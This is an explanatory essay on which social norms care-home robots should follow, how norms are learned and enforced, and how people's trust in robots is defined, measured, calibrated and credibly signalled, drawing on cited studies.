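Philosophers of technology have objected that robotics researchers tend to treat norms as descriptions of good behaviour. A norm exists because enough people follow it and demand that others do too, but that does not make it good. Social norms helped to uphold racial segregation in the United States and to keep women out of politics in many countries.

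Critics also doubt that any way of choosing a robot's norms is safe. If managers and experts choose, they will probably pick the norms of their own group, or impose what they think is good for everyone else. The robot might then refuse a second biscuit to a resident with diabetes who knows the risk and wants it anyway. If the residents vote and 21 out of 40 want the robot to say grace before it serves lunch, the other 19 have to sit through a prayer they may not share. If the robot learns by watching, it may learn norms that people follow against their own wishes. It may also learn norms that people are about to abandon, because the first people to abandon a norm look just like people who are breaking it.

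The best reply is that a robot without social norms would still favor some people over others. It would have to serve people in some order, and if it began with whoever was nearest, the slowest residents would often come last. A designer could replace the home's norms with general ethical principles, but she would interpret them according to her own community's norms, and she knows less about the home than its residents do. The objection is therefore a reason to choose norms carefully and let people challenge them. Critics mostly accept that robots need norms of some kind.

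Another possible reply is to rely less on fixed norms. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) suggests that favouring a model's judgement over rules is in principle more robust when circumstances change. If a stomach bug spread through the home, a robot with good judgement might stop offering biscuits from a shared plate before anyone updated its instructions. But rules are easier to predict and check, which matters to residents who live with the robot.

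### Three hard cases

Suppose the white residents expect staff to serve the home's only Black resident last, and most of the staff go along with it. This is a norm by the definition above. A robot that learned by watching might find as much evidence for it as for the norm about walking frames. The robot would also apply the norm at every meal, whereas a kind care assistant might sometimes ignore it.

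The robot clearly should not follow this norm. Olson and Forbus gave their learner a ban on unfair treatment that no teaching can override. A ban like that would rule the norm out, but only if the robot recognised the treatment as unfair. It might not if it had learned a harmless-sounding rule such as "serve the table by the window last". The robot also cannot reject every norm that ranks people, because it would then reject the walking-frame norm too.

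One way to tell the two norms apart is to ask whether the people a norm disadvantages could accept the reason for it. Residents without walking frames can accept a short wait, partly because they may need a frame themselves one day. The Black resident has no comparable reason to accept always being served last. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) develops a similar idea, in which an AI system interprets rules as the results of agreements that the people concerned would reach. On this view, a sign that reserves a road for emergency vehicles may no longer have a purpose once the emergency is over. In the care home, the robot should serve the Black resident in her turn. It should also tell the manager what it has observed, because the other residents may still put her last when the robot isn't there.

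A norm that most people privately reject is harder to spot. In the earlier example, every resident is tired of the afternoon news but believes that the others insist on it. A robot that turns on the news each day would please nobody and make the norm look more popular than it is. In the earlier snack-line calculation, seeing four people queue raised the belief in a norm to 0.77. If a new resident also saw two robots queue and counted them as people, her belief would rise to 0.92. But the robots might have learned the norm from the same four people, in which case they would add no new evidence.

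Switching to another channel would not help much, since the residents would probably think the robot had broken down. It would be better for staff to ask everyone privately and announce the result. On Bicchieri's account, the norm depends on what residents believe the others expect, so it should weaken once they learn that nobody else wants the news either.

Residents and staff may also have different norms. Care assistants may think it's enough to knock and walk in, while residents expect them to wait for an answer. A robot that pooled the corrections it received would tend to side with whoever corrected it most. If 15 staff each corrected it ten times and 40 residents each corrected it once, 79% of the corrections would come from staff. Giving each person one vote instead would give residents 73% of the votes, but this isn't obviously right either, because residents shouldn't be able to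 outvote the nurses about the medicine cabinet.

Whose norms a robot follows should depend on whose interests those norms protect. A resident's bedroom is her home, so her expectations should normally decide how the robot enters it, but staff also need a say because they have to reach her if she falls. Both groups might accept a rule that the robot knocks, waits for an answer, and goes in without one only if it has reason to think she needs help. The manager can ask residents and staff directly, since they are in the same building, rather than have a language model propose such a compromise by predicting what each group would accept.

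### Why arbitrary rules may be useful

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, argue that norms that seem pointless can help a group, which may be a reason for a robot's designer to include them. They call a rule important if one person's compliance directly benefits someone else, and silly if it has no such material effect. A ban on speeding is important, and most dress codes are silly. They stress that a silly rule can mean a great deal to the people who follow it.

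Their main example is the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke every part over a grill, including the feathers, and use only dark feathers. Ethnographers found that the men carried 402 arrows on nine foraging trips and used nine of them. One man makes longer arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him. An AI system that learned to make arrows but skipped every step that didn't improve them would break the same norms.

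To show how silly rules could help, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 agents, with 1,000 groups for each setting. Some agents always punish violations and others never do. Agents meet in pairs, with one as the potential victim of a violation and the other as a bystander. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. If θ is the share of punishers, the victim's expected payoff is therefore

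θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1.

Belonging to the group is worthwhile when θ is above 0.5, ignoring the small loss punishers take to show they are punishers. The agents don't know θ, but they estimate it from the bystanders they see, and they can leave for a payoff of 0.

An agent estimates the share of punishers in its group as α ÷ (α + β), where α counts punishers and β counts non-punishers, including some imaginary ones that represent its initial belief. A confident agent starts with α = 30 and β = 20, and a shaken one with α = 1.2 and β = 0.8, so both estimate 60%. After seeing one non-punisher, the confident agent's estimate falls only to 30 ÷ 51, or 59%, but the shaken agent's falls to 1.2 ÷ 3, or 40%. The shaken agent may then leave a group that was worth staying in. Silly rules let it watch more bystanders while little is at stake. If nine out of ten interactions involve silly rules, it sees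 ten bystanders for every important interaction.

| Agents' confidence | True share of punishers | What many silly rules did |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | only added costs, so groups shrank or collapsed more often |
| Shaken without good reason | 60% | about 75% of groups lasted 250 time steps, with 50 members on average |
| Shaken with good reason | 40% | groups collapsed sooner, which left their members better off |

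The benefits in the last two rows depend on punishers giving up very little to signal their type. When groups had fewer silly rules, those that survived a groundless loss of confidence first lost most of their members.

The model also assumes that anyone who punishes people for breaking silly rules will punish them for breaking important ones. In the care home, a resident who sees people object to queue-jumping might conclude that they would also object if a visitor took her purse. She would be wrong if the people who object most to queue-jumping ignore theft.

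In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) found a second possible benefit in a simulation with reinforcement learners. Eight agents at a time collected berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 kinds was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, when it cut the value of later berries to 1 point. The agents could punish each other with a beam, which took 20 points from the punisher and 35 from the target. In some groups, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate it appeared in a different colour to the others, and whoever punished it gained a net 15 points.

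In *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) found that agents learned to avoid a poisonous berry only when eating it was taboo. The agents spent even less time poisoned when a harmless berry was taboo as well. The extra taboo also seemed to prevent relapses into punishing agents that had done nothing wrong. However, it raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training, since punishing agents over a harmless berry is wasteful. The researchers explain that an agent that has learned to punish one violation can punish any other, but it has to learn to avoid each forbidden berry separately. The silly rule therefore gives the group more practice at punishing, and better punishment teaches everyone to avoid the poison.

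These agents learned everything from scratch, and the software marked offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them. Older people who have lived with norms all their lives may not need such practice. The simulations show that silly rules can help a group, but not that the biscuit line helps this one.

### What a robot should do about them

A robot also has simpler reasons to follow a silly rule. Breaking it will offend residents, and following it usually takes little effort. The designer may also be wrong about which rules are silly. Köster and colleagues mention communities in Latin America that add a handful of ash to the pot when they cook maize. People there generally can't explain the custom, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, which can be fatal. In the care home, the man who pours the tea may go last because that keeps the hot teapot away from the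 walking frames.

When a robot can't follow every norm, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend that it break the silly ones first. A robot that treated all enforced rules as equally important might deliver someone's medication late because it wouldn't cut through the snack line.

They leave open whether robots should help to enforce silly rules. In their model, robots that ignore violations could make a group look less willing to enforce its rules than it is. Suppose 60% of the people in the home would object to a violation, and a quarter of all bystanders are robots that never do. A resident who counted the robots as people would see objections only 0.75 × 60% = 45% of the time, which is below the level at which membership is worthwhile in the model. This would mislead her if the robots ignored queue-jumping but would call a nurse about a theft. Conversely, if a robot scolded queue-jumpers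 but couldn't recognise a theft, the home would look safer than it is. The robot could follow the biscuit rule itself and leave the scolding to people.

Designers must also stop robots from treating mere habits as rules. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested this with language models that debated exam questions. Two models shared their reasoning with a newcomer only if its messages followed a hidden norm, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". The study used 48 such norms. A newcomer that only remembered earlier debates mostly failed to follow the norms, even when it was a frontier model from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet series. Extra software for working out the norms helped, but the results varied a lot.

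In a further test, the established models also had odd habits that nobody enforced. The newcomers that followed the norm best also copied more of these habits, and kept copying them when the researchers penalised it. GPT-5.6 Sol did not mistake such habits for norms in NormGym, though it had already mastered the norms in that test. A care-home robot that copied habits could create new norms by accident. If it always offered the chair by the window to the same resident because she usually sat there, the other residents might come to think of the chair as hers.

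### Whether a robot's norms are those of a person in its role

A norm that suits a care assistant may not suit a robot that does part of the same job. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) that what is appropriate for an AI system depends partly on its relationship with the person. In one of their examples, a user tells a chatbot that they feel lonely and depressed, and it replies that it can't discuss personal matters and suggests looking for help elsewhere. This reply might be acceptable from a maths tutor but seems badly wrong from a mental health screener.

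One framework describes relationships by four functions: care, hierarchy, transaction and mating. Friends, for example, should care for each other without keeping track of favours, whereas a shop assistant and a customer may trade without caring much about each other.

Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, surveyed 432 US adults about these functions. Participants imagined a world ten years from now and judged how each party should behave in seven relationships:

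- fellow workers
- supervisor and assistant
- teacher and student
- mental health provider and patient
- customer and seller
- long-term romantic partners
- close friends

In one condition both parties were human, and in the other one of them was a superintelligent AI.

Participants often resisted applying norms of care and mating to relationships with an AI, even where they strongly endorsed them between people. They also wanted humans to have at least as much authority as the AI in nearly every relationship. They thought a human student, for instance, should have as much authority as an AI teacher. Other norms hardly changed. On a scale where 0 means the answers about humans and about AIs had identical distributions and 1 means the distributions didn't overlap, the difference was 0.08 for romantic behaviour between teacher and student and 0.15 for transactions between romantic partners.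 Participants rejected romantic behaviour between teacher and student in both cases.

People don't always judge machines differently from humans. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) asked participants to rate responses in a bargaining game where one player proposes a split and the other responds. Their ratings of human and language-model responders did not differ significantly (p = 0.171), although this doesn't prove that participants held both to the same norm.

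The survey's results may not carry over to a snack robot, because the robot is far from superintelligent and the participants were not choosing care for themselves. But the finding about authority is a reason for caution. A resident may well resent a robot telling them to go to the back of the line, even though a care assistant can give the same instruction.

Some norms should differ for robots because robots differ from people. A robot doesn't get tired, so it has less excuse for being short with someone at the end of a shift. It doesn't eat, so it can refuse a biscuit without snubbing anyone. Earp and colleagues also point out that the company behind an AI system is a third party to the relationship. A resident who tells a care assistant a secret may expect the assistant to keep it, but a robot's recordings may reach a company she has never heard of, so the robot should have a norm of warning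 her, which a human assistant doesn't need. Designers can start from the norms for a person in the role, but they should then ask residents and staff which ones should change.

### How robots affect people's norms

Robots may also change how people behave. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, people sometimes gave an answer they could see was wrong because everyone else had given it. Researchers have since run similar experiments with groups of robots. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which people conformed to the robots and two in which they did not. It also cites evidence that children conform more than adults.

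In one experiment, 17 students and researchers at Ghent University each sat between two Furhat robots, talking heads with projected faces. In each of 21 trials, the participant chose which of two words better described a set of images, heard the robots' answers, and could then change the choice.

| Robots that disagreed with the participant | Trials | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 87 | 0 (0%) |
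| Only the robot that talked about human values | 106 | 3 (2.8%) |
| Only the other robot | 98 | 1 (1.0%) |
| Both | 66 | 15 (22.7%) |

The counts follow from the percentages in the paper. Participants were much more likely to give way, and took longer to decide, when both robots disagreed with them. When only one robot disagreed, it made no significant difference whether that robot was the one that had talked about human experience.

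The effect is based on only 15 changed answers. The researchers had also picked images that both words described about equally well, so a participant could reasonably take the robots' answers as information. They did not compare the robots with human partners. Still, many norms are similarly ambiguous, and a new resident who isn't sure whether to wait for the others before eating may well follow two robots that seem sure.

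A robot can lose this influence by behaving badly itself. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) had 50 people talk and make joint decisions with Pepper, a humanoid robot. People became more suspicious when Pepper made conversational mistakes, especially if it was behaving expressively. According to IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says*, these mistakes also reduced Pepper's influence on their decisions.

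People may also be less honest with a robot if they think it can't learn. In studies described in the University of Turku's *Are you willing to steal from a robot?*, participants imagined that a human or robot cashier had charged them too little. The cashier was either a fast or a slow learner, meaning more or less able to improve if customers reported errors. Participants were more dishonest when the robot was a slow learner, but a human cashier's speed of learning made no difference. *Robots' Ability to Learn from Errors*, a conference abstract on this work by Buttazzoni, Drosinou and colleagues (2026), likewise reports that people in an online survey were more willing to tell the store about billing errors if the robot could learn, and that emotional experience accounted for part of the effect.

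The abstract gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect, and people may behave differently with real money. Some participants may also have thought it pointless to report an error that the robot would make again, rather than felt free to steal. This doesn't explain why a human cashier's slowness made no difference, unless people report a human's error for other reasons, such as not wanting to get the cashier into trouble.

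If the effect is real, it matters for a robot that learns norms from corrections. A resident who receives her neighbour's pudding by mistake may keep it if she thinks the robot will never learn, so the robot does not get the correction it needs. Staff could tell residents what happens when they report a mistake, and the robot could show them the next day that it has changed.

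## What trust and trustworthiness are, and when trust is well placed

Residents who correct the robot are already judging what it can do. They make a similar judgement when it brings their tablets and they decide whether to swallow them. People would ordinarily call this trust, but the word covers several things. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, distinguish trustworthiness, trust as an attitude, and trusting behaviour. Philosophers also distinguish trust from reliance.

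Trust is a person's willingness to depend on an agent in a matter where it could let her down. Trusting behaviour is an act that leaves her worse off if the agent fails, whatever her reasons for it. Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will work, whatever one thinks of its motives. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of an agent that make it right to trust it in a given matter. These usually go together, but each can occur alone:

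- Trust: a resident would happily take tablets from the robot, which often mixes people up, but a nurse still brings hers.
- Trusting behaviour: another resident swallows whatever the same robot brings, because she doesn't want to make a fuss. She would rather not depend on it and doesn't expect the tablets to be right.
- Reliance: a third resident sets her watch by the snack round. The round is often late, but she has nowhere to be.
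- Trustworthiness: a better robot never makes a mistake, but on its first morning nobody will take anything from it.

Studies also find gaps between the trust people report and how they act. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their minds about as much after advice from either. A questionnaire alone would have suggested distrust. Everett and colleagues also point out that engineers can build a reliable system but can't program people's trust in it, because people infer trustworthiness from whatever cues they notice.

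Wagner and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, use game theory to define when a choice shows trust. A person chooses first, without knowing what the other party will do, and four conditions must hold:

1. If she takes the trusting action, her outcome depends on what the other party does.
2. If she doesn't, her outcome hardly depends on it.
3. She does best if she trusts and the other party comes through, second best if she doesn't trust, and worst if she trusts and it fails her.
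4. She believes that it is likely enough to come through.

In a test of these conditions, 128 people read short stories about investing, hiring or finding an exit. Participants agreed 93% of the time that the stories meeting the conditions involved trust. They agreed only 66% of the time that the other stories did not involve trust, so people also see trust in situations that don't meet the definition.

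The third condition matters in a care home. If no nurse is on duty, going without heart tablets may be worse for a resident than risking the wrong ones. She then has no better choice than to take what the robot brings, so taking it does not show that she trusts the robot.

### Betrayal, interest and commitment

In her 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust", the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trusting someone means relying on their goodwill, so we can feel betrayed when they let us down. Mere reliance leaves us open only to disappointment. Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his regular habits, but they would not have felt betrayed if he had overslept. Nor would the resident who sets her watch by the snack round if it came late.

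On this account, nobody can trust a robot that has no goodwill. Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, conclude that a robot can disappoint people but cannot betray them, because betrayal requires both self-interest and an intention to harm. This definition of betrayal seems too narrow, since a nurse who gossips thoughtlessly about a resident's diagnosis betrays the resident without meaning any harm. Their conclusion about robots holds up better, because the nurse could have cared about the resident but didn't, while a robot that repeats the diagnosis was never able to care.

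Russell Hardin describes trust as a belief in encapsulated interest, which doesn't require goodwill. I trust you when I think you have a reason of your own to take my interests seriously, typically because you want our relationship to continue. A designer could reward a robot for keeping residents satisfied, which looks a little like such a reason. But when a resident stops dealing with the robot, it loses nothing that matters to it, unless a lower reward counts as a loss.

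Katherine Hawley objected to explaining trust in terms of interests. An honourable opponent may work openly against me, so I can't count on his help, but I have no reason to distrust him. On Hawley's account, I trust a nurse to bring my tablets if I think she is committed to bringing them and I count on her to do so. If I think she has that commitment but don't count on her to keep it, I distrust her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains that the trustee's motives don't distinguish trust from reliance. Hawley's account explains why people can decline to rely on something without distrusting it. In an example from a University of St Andrews page on her work, I don't rely on my table to tell the time, but it would be strange to say that I distrust it.

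The philosopher Kelsall also defines trust in terms of commitment, but doesn't require actual reliance. Roughly, trusting you means believing that you would keep a commitment if I relied on you to keep it. So the resident who would happily take her tablets from the robot, but has never had to, can still trust it, provided she thinks it has a commitment.

A robot probably can't have a commitment. If it tells a care home resident "I'll be back with your tablets at four", it uses the words of a promise, but it can't owe her anything or make amends if it doesn't come. The home can, and it probably already made that commitment in her care plan. Hawley's account therefore suggests that she relies on the robot and trusts the home.

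Some philosophers conclude that it is a mistake to talk of trusting AI. Everett and colleagues reply that people may still treat AI systems as things they can trust. In one study they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Much of this dispute is about what "trust" means. If it is used broadly to mean willingness to depend on something, residents can trust a robot, and psychologists can measure whether they do. But the philosophers are right that, in practice, a resident who is given the wrong tablets needs someone to hold to account.

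### Trusting the home behind the robot

The obvious candidate for a resident's trust is the deployer, the person or organisation that puts the robot to work and answers for it. Baier's account applies to the manager and the nurses, who can bear a resident goodwill, but less clearly to a company that owns forty homes. Hardin's applies if the home wants to keep its residents. But the home has little reason to worry about losing a frail resident who can't easily move elsewhere, so her trust may depend on visits from a daughter or the possibility of an inspection.

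Hawley's account fits a care home best, though she had doubts about trusting groups. Her main reason, according to Bennett's *Trusting groups* (2023), was that the distinction between trust and reliance does not carry over to groups. *Political Trust Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) gives a more hopeful account of trust in public officials, treating it as a judgement about what commitments they have and whether they fulfil them, rather than whether they want to serve one's interests. A care home seems an easier case than a government because a resident can often say who promised her what.

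Wacquez and colleagues complain that research on social robots almost entirely ignores trust in the institutions that design, build and deploy them. This omission can benefit those institutions. Everett and colleagues warn that presenting an AI system as a trustworthy agent may shift responsibility away from its developers. A manager who tells a family that "the robot let your mother down" similarly shifts responsibility from the institution to the robot.

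However, people who trust a care home still need to judge its robot separately. A manager may keep every promise she can and still have bought a robot that mistakes one white-haired resident for another.

### Performance trust and moral trust

In *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, Malle and Ullman (2023) explain that "Do you trust X?" is often too vague a question and "Do you trust X to do Y?" is better. When nobody can specify the tasks in advance, Malle and Ullman measure what people expect of the robot more generally. Their questionnaire therefore measures perceived trustworthiness, which may differ from how trustworthy the robot is.

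Malle and Ullman began with the idea that there are two kinds of trust, one in an agent's capacity and one in its character. Participants placed 62 words on a scale between the two, but their answers fitted four dimensions better, which Malle and Ullman named Capable, Reliable, Ethical and Sincere. In a later study, 92 people sorted 41 words into between two and six groups and named the groups themselves. 74% made at least four groups, although fewer would have been less work. The most common names matched the four dimensions plus a fifth, with labels such as "caring" and "kind".

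The second version of the questionnaire therefore has five dimensions of four items each. Reliable and Competent make up performance trust, and the other three make up moral trust. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists all 20 items.

| First version | Items | Second version | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | reliable, predictable, someone you can count on, consistent | Reliable | reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent |
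| Capable | capable, skilled, competent, meticulous | Competent | competent, skilled, capable, meticulous |
| Ethical | ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity | Ethical | ethical, principled, moral, has integrity |
| Sincere | sincere, genuine, candid, authentic | Transparent | transparent, genuine, sincere, candid |
| (none) | | Benevolent | benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill |

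In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle (2019) tested whether the first version could detect gains and losses of trust. They recruited 798 people online and analysed the answers of 759. Each participant read about a robot in an airport, a bar, a nuclear facility or an aeroplane and rated it from 0 to 7 on all 16 items. Participants then read that the robot's behaviour had improved or worsened on one dimension, and rated it again. For example, some read that a robot choosing airport travellers for body searches had gone from completing its task 7 times out of 10 to completing it 10 times, or only 4. Others read that it had gone from following most of the airport's procedures to following all of them, or disregarding them. The four settings, four dimensions and two directions of change made 32 scenarios, each read by about 25 people.

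The scores rose and fell as intended, but the four dimensions moved in pairs, Reliable with Capable and Ethical with Sincere. A statistical analysis of the changes found just two components, one containing all eight performance items and the other all eight moral items.

The test was not entirely fair to the four-part version, because the changes meant to affect capability and sincerity had little effect on any score. In his 2021 doctoral dissertation, Ullman found more separation between the dimensions. For example, news that an agent had been kind changed the Benevolent scores more than the others. But Malle and Ullman acknowledge that the dimensions correlate highly and that analyses usually find two factors. A care home could reasonably report one score for performance and one for morals, and treat differences among the five dimensions as tentative.

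*Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) criticises the reliance on written descriptions, which may not show how the questionnaire works when people meet a robot. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) describes an experiment with a real 32-centimetre-tall humanoid robot. After a staged breach of trust, moral trust fell significantly (p = 0.003) but performance trust did not (p = 0.07). This gives some support for treating the two as separate, but technical problems left usable data from only 14 participants, too few to show that performance trust did not change.

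### Whether moral ratings make sense for a machine

A robot is not fully a moral agent, so one might object that it makes no sense to ask how "sincere" or "kind" it is. The questionnaire partly allows for this by letting participants answer "Does Not Fit" to any item.

In *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (Claure, Candon and colleagues, 2024), 40 people played the video game Space Invaders against a robot called Shutter, while a second robot, Nao, helped the two players. Nao helped both equally in the first round and favoured one of them for half of each later round. On a questionnaire about Nao, participants marked 41.4% of the moral items as not applicable, but only 5.2% of the performance items.

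Among people who rated Nao's morals, moral trust depended on what the robot had done, averaging 4.21 after the fair round and about 2.6 after each unfair one. Everett and colleagues argue that moral trust requires only that people evaluate a system morally, whether or not it has any morals. This seems right as a claim about psychology, but it applies only to people who do evaluate the robot morally, and a large minority of the answers came from people who wouldn't.

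Missing answers were also more common among participants whom Nao had favoured, who marked 50.4% of the moral items as not applicable, compared with 32.5% among those who had lost out. People presumably see a moral question in a robot's behaviour more easily when that behaviour disadvantages them. An average that leaves these answers out may therefore compare different sorts of people, and researchers should report the share of missing answers beside it.

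The objection also applies less to some items than to others. A robot can be "principled" in the modest sense that it follows the rule about residents' privacy even when a visitor presses it for information, and staff can check whether it does. "Has goodwill" is harder to interpret this way. A resident who ticks it may be thinking of the nurses who sent the robot.

### Why one robot has several right levels of trust

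Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the robot is at each task. Overtrust exceeds the robot's trustworthiness, and undertrust falls short of it. Suppose the care-home robot delivers trays correctly 95% of the time but recognises residents only 60% of the time. A nurse who averaged the two would expect it to succeed at either task 77.5% of the time, which is too low for delivering trays and too high for recognising residents. If a job requires both abilities and the errors are independent, the robot gets it right only 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% of the time.

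Whether to depend on the robot also depends on the stakes. Wagner and colleagues require that success be likely enough, without fixing a number. One can work it out by comparing expected outcomes. Let m be the value to the resident if she depends on the robot and it succeeds, v the value if it fails, and n the value of not depending on it. Depending on it is worthwhile when its success rate is above

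(n − v) ÷ (m − v).

With some invented values, the results are as follows:

| Task | Success rate | m | n | v | Rate needed | Depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring a lunch tray | 95% | 10 | 8 | 0 | 80% | yes |
| Greet a resident by name | 60% | 10 | 5 | 0 | 50% | yes |
| Recognise a resident and give her tablets | 60% | 10 | 8 | −190 | 99% | no |

In the last two rows, the robot uses the same ability and succeeds at the same rate. A resident with calibrated trust expects the same of the robot in both cases, but she should accept the greeting and refuse the tablets. Even a robot that recognised 95% of residents would not be good enough for the medicine round.

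A success rate can also hide differences within a task. If the robot recognises 90% of faces in daylight and 30% at night, and works as much by day as at night, its average is 60%. The nurse needs to know both figures, not just the average.

Not everyone accepts that trust can be divided up like this. Wacquez and colleagues quote the philosopher Lars Hertzberg, who thought that if I trust someone, there can't be particular respects in which I distrust him. Otherwise I would be keeping the final judgement for myself, and so relying on him rather than trusting him. This seems too strong even for people, since one can trust a friend with a secret but not with the car. A resident should keep the final judgement when dealing with a robot.

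### The robot in the smoke

The best-known evidence of overtrust comes from a staged fire. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, had people follow a robot to a meeting room, then tested whether they would follow it out in an emergency. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the researchers recruited 42 volunteers, mostly students, without telling them the study's purpose. The robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove round in circles.

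While each volunteer sat in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. The volunteer came out to find the robot, now lit up, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the way they had come in.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had seen it guide badly a few minutes earlier. Another 16 took part in follow-ups with worse failures. In some, an experimenter said that the robot had broken down. In others, it pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Wagner and colleagues later combined the results and reported that 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail followed it or stood by it, as did all 13 who hadn't. This means that 14 of the 16 people in the follow-ups did so. The combined figures may overstate how many people followed the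 robot, because they also count anyone who only waited beside it in the smoke.

It is less certain that these people trusted the robot. When asked afterwards, 81% said that following it meant they had trusted it, but Wagner and colleagues suspect that they inferred this from having followed it. Many had not noticed the exit sign, so they may not have realised that they had a choice. If so, following the robot was not trust by the researchers' own definition. Others correctly assumed that the danger was part of an experiment. The distinction matters little for safety, because a person who follows a robot into a blocked room is in danger whether or not she trusts it.

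The result was surprising because simulations had suggested the opposite. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people recruited online navigated a virtual maze and chose before each of two rounds whether to use a robot guide. After bad guidance, self-reported trust was 53% lower. Wagner and colleagues add that decisions to follow the robot fell by 50% after one failure when a simulated character's survival was at stake. They fell by 30% when only a money bonus was at stake, and some people kept using a robot they said they didn't trust because it seemed better than no guide. A care home that wants to know what residents would do in a fire would probably learn more from a drill than from a questionnaire.

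Wagner and colleagues report a study in which a robot waited outside a locked student dormitory and asked people to let it in. Groups let it in about 70% of the time. When the robot pretended to be delivering food, individuals let it in about 80% of the time. Fifteen people thought it might be carrying a bomb, and thirteen of them opened the door anyway. It would be odd to say that these thirteen trusted the robot. They may have found it awkward to refuse.

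Everett and colleagues cite evidence that people also overtrust on-screen advice when making financial decisions and when telling combatants from civilians. In a simulated flight task, people who received automated on-screen recommendations made more errors than those who received none, both by acting wrongly and by failing to act.

### Calibration in 2026

Everett and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop assuming more trust is better. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, apply this to interpreting questionnaire scores. They showed people short videos about facial recognition, used by the police in one study (711 people) and for payments in another (227 people). Participants filled in a trust scale and described their trust in words. The researchers recommend aiming for moderate to high trust, and treat "I trust it completely" as a possible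 sign of overtrust.

This is a useful argument against aiming for the highest score, but it can't show whether anyone's trust is calibrated, because the studies did not measure how well the systems worked. Moderate trust would still be far too much for a robot that gets half the tablets wrong. Beltrão and colleagues acknowledge that the scores need interpreting in context.

A robot's manner can also change how much people trust it without changing its abilities. In *What's on your mind?* (Ning, Centeio Jorge and colleagues, 2026), 40 people discussed personal concerns with a robot over three rounds of a made-up card-reading game. Cognitive trust, the belief that the robot was competent and reliable, formed early. Affective trust, the belief that it cared about them, grew more slowly. A robot with a warm manner earned more of both than a distant one that gave the same information about the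 cards, and people were also more certain of their judgements about it. The warm robot also remembered names and earlier topics, which could fairly count as competence. But its friendliness was no evidence of how well it read cards, and even less of how well it would read the label on a medicine box.

To find out whether its residents' trust is calibrated, a care home has to compare what they expect of the robot with what it does. Staff could ask each resident how many of the next 20 trays the robot will deliver correctly and how many of 20 people it will recognise, then compare the answers with its records. A resident who answers 18 and 17 expects 90% for trays, slightly below the true 95%, and 85% for faces, far above the true 60%. Staff should look at each resident's answers separately, because an average can hide errors. If half the residents expect the robot to recognise 90% of people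 and half expect 30%, their average matches the true 60% even though every resident is wrong.

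## What makes a signal of trustworthiness credible

Records of the robot's work are little help to people who have never seen them. When a woman is about to move into the care home, the manager tells her daughter that the robot is very reliable. The manager might say the same about a bad robot, so the daughter needs a credible signal, one that a home with an untrustworthy robot could not send or would not find worth sending. Economists have studied such signals in job applicants, and biologists in peacocks.

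### When words are enough

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it does not directly affect anyone's payoff. Such statements can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a firm that can assign Sally either a demanding job or an easy one, when only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. If the easy job would bore her with high ability and the demanding job would overwhelm her with low ability, she has no reason to lie, and the firm can ask her. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, she will claim high ability in either case and the firm will learn nothing.

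A manager has reason to praise the home's only robot whether or not it is good. She is more credible when she advises the daughter which of two robots is better at guiding residents to the dining room, because the home gains nothing from a bad match. The daughter can usually also believe the manager if she admits that the robot confuses two of the residents, because few homes would invent such a fault.

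Farrell and Rabin describe an in-between case, modeled by Crawford and Sobel, in which the speaker wants to exaggerate, but only to a degree. Suppose the robot's ability could be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the manager wants the daughter to overestimate it by 10 points. The daughter can't believe an exact figure, because if she subtracted 10 from whatever she heard, the manager would add 20.

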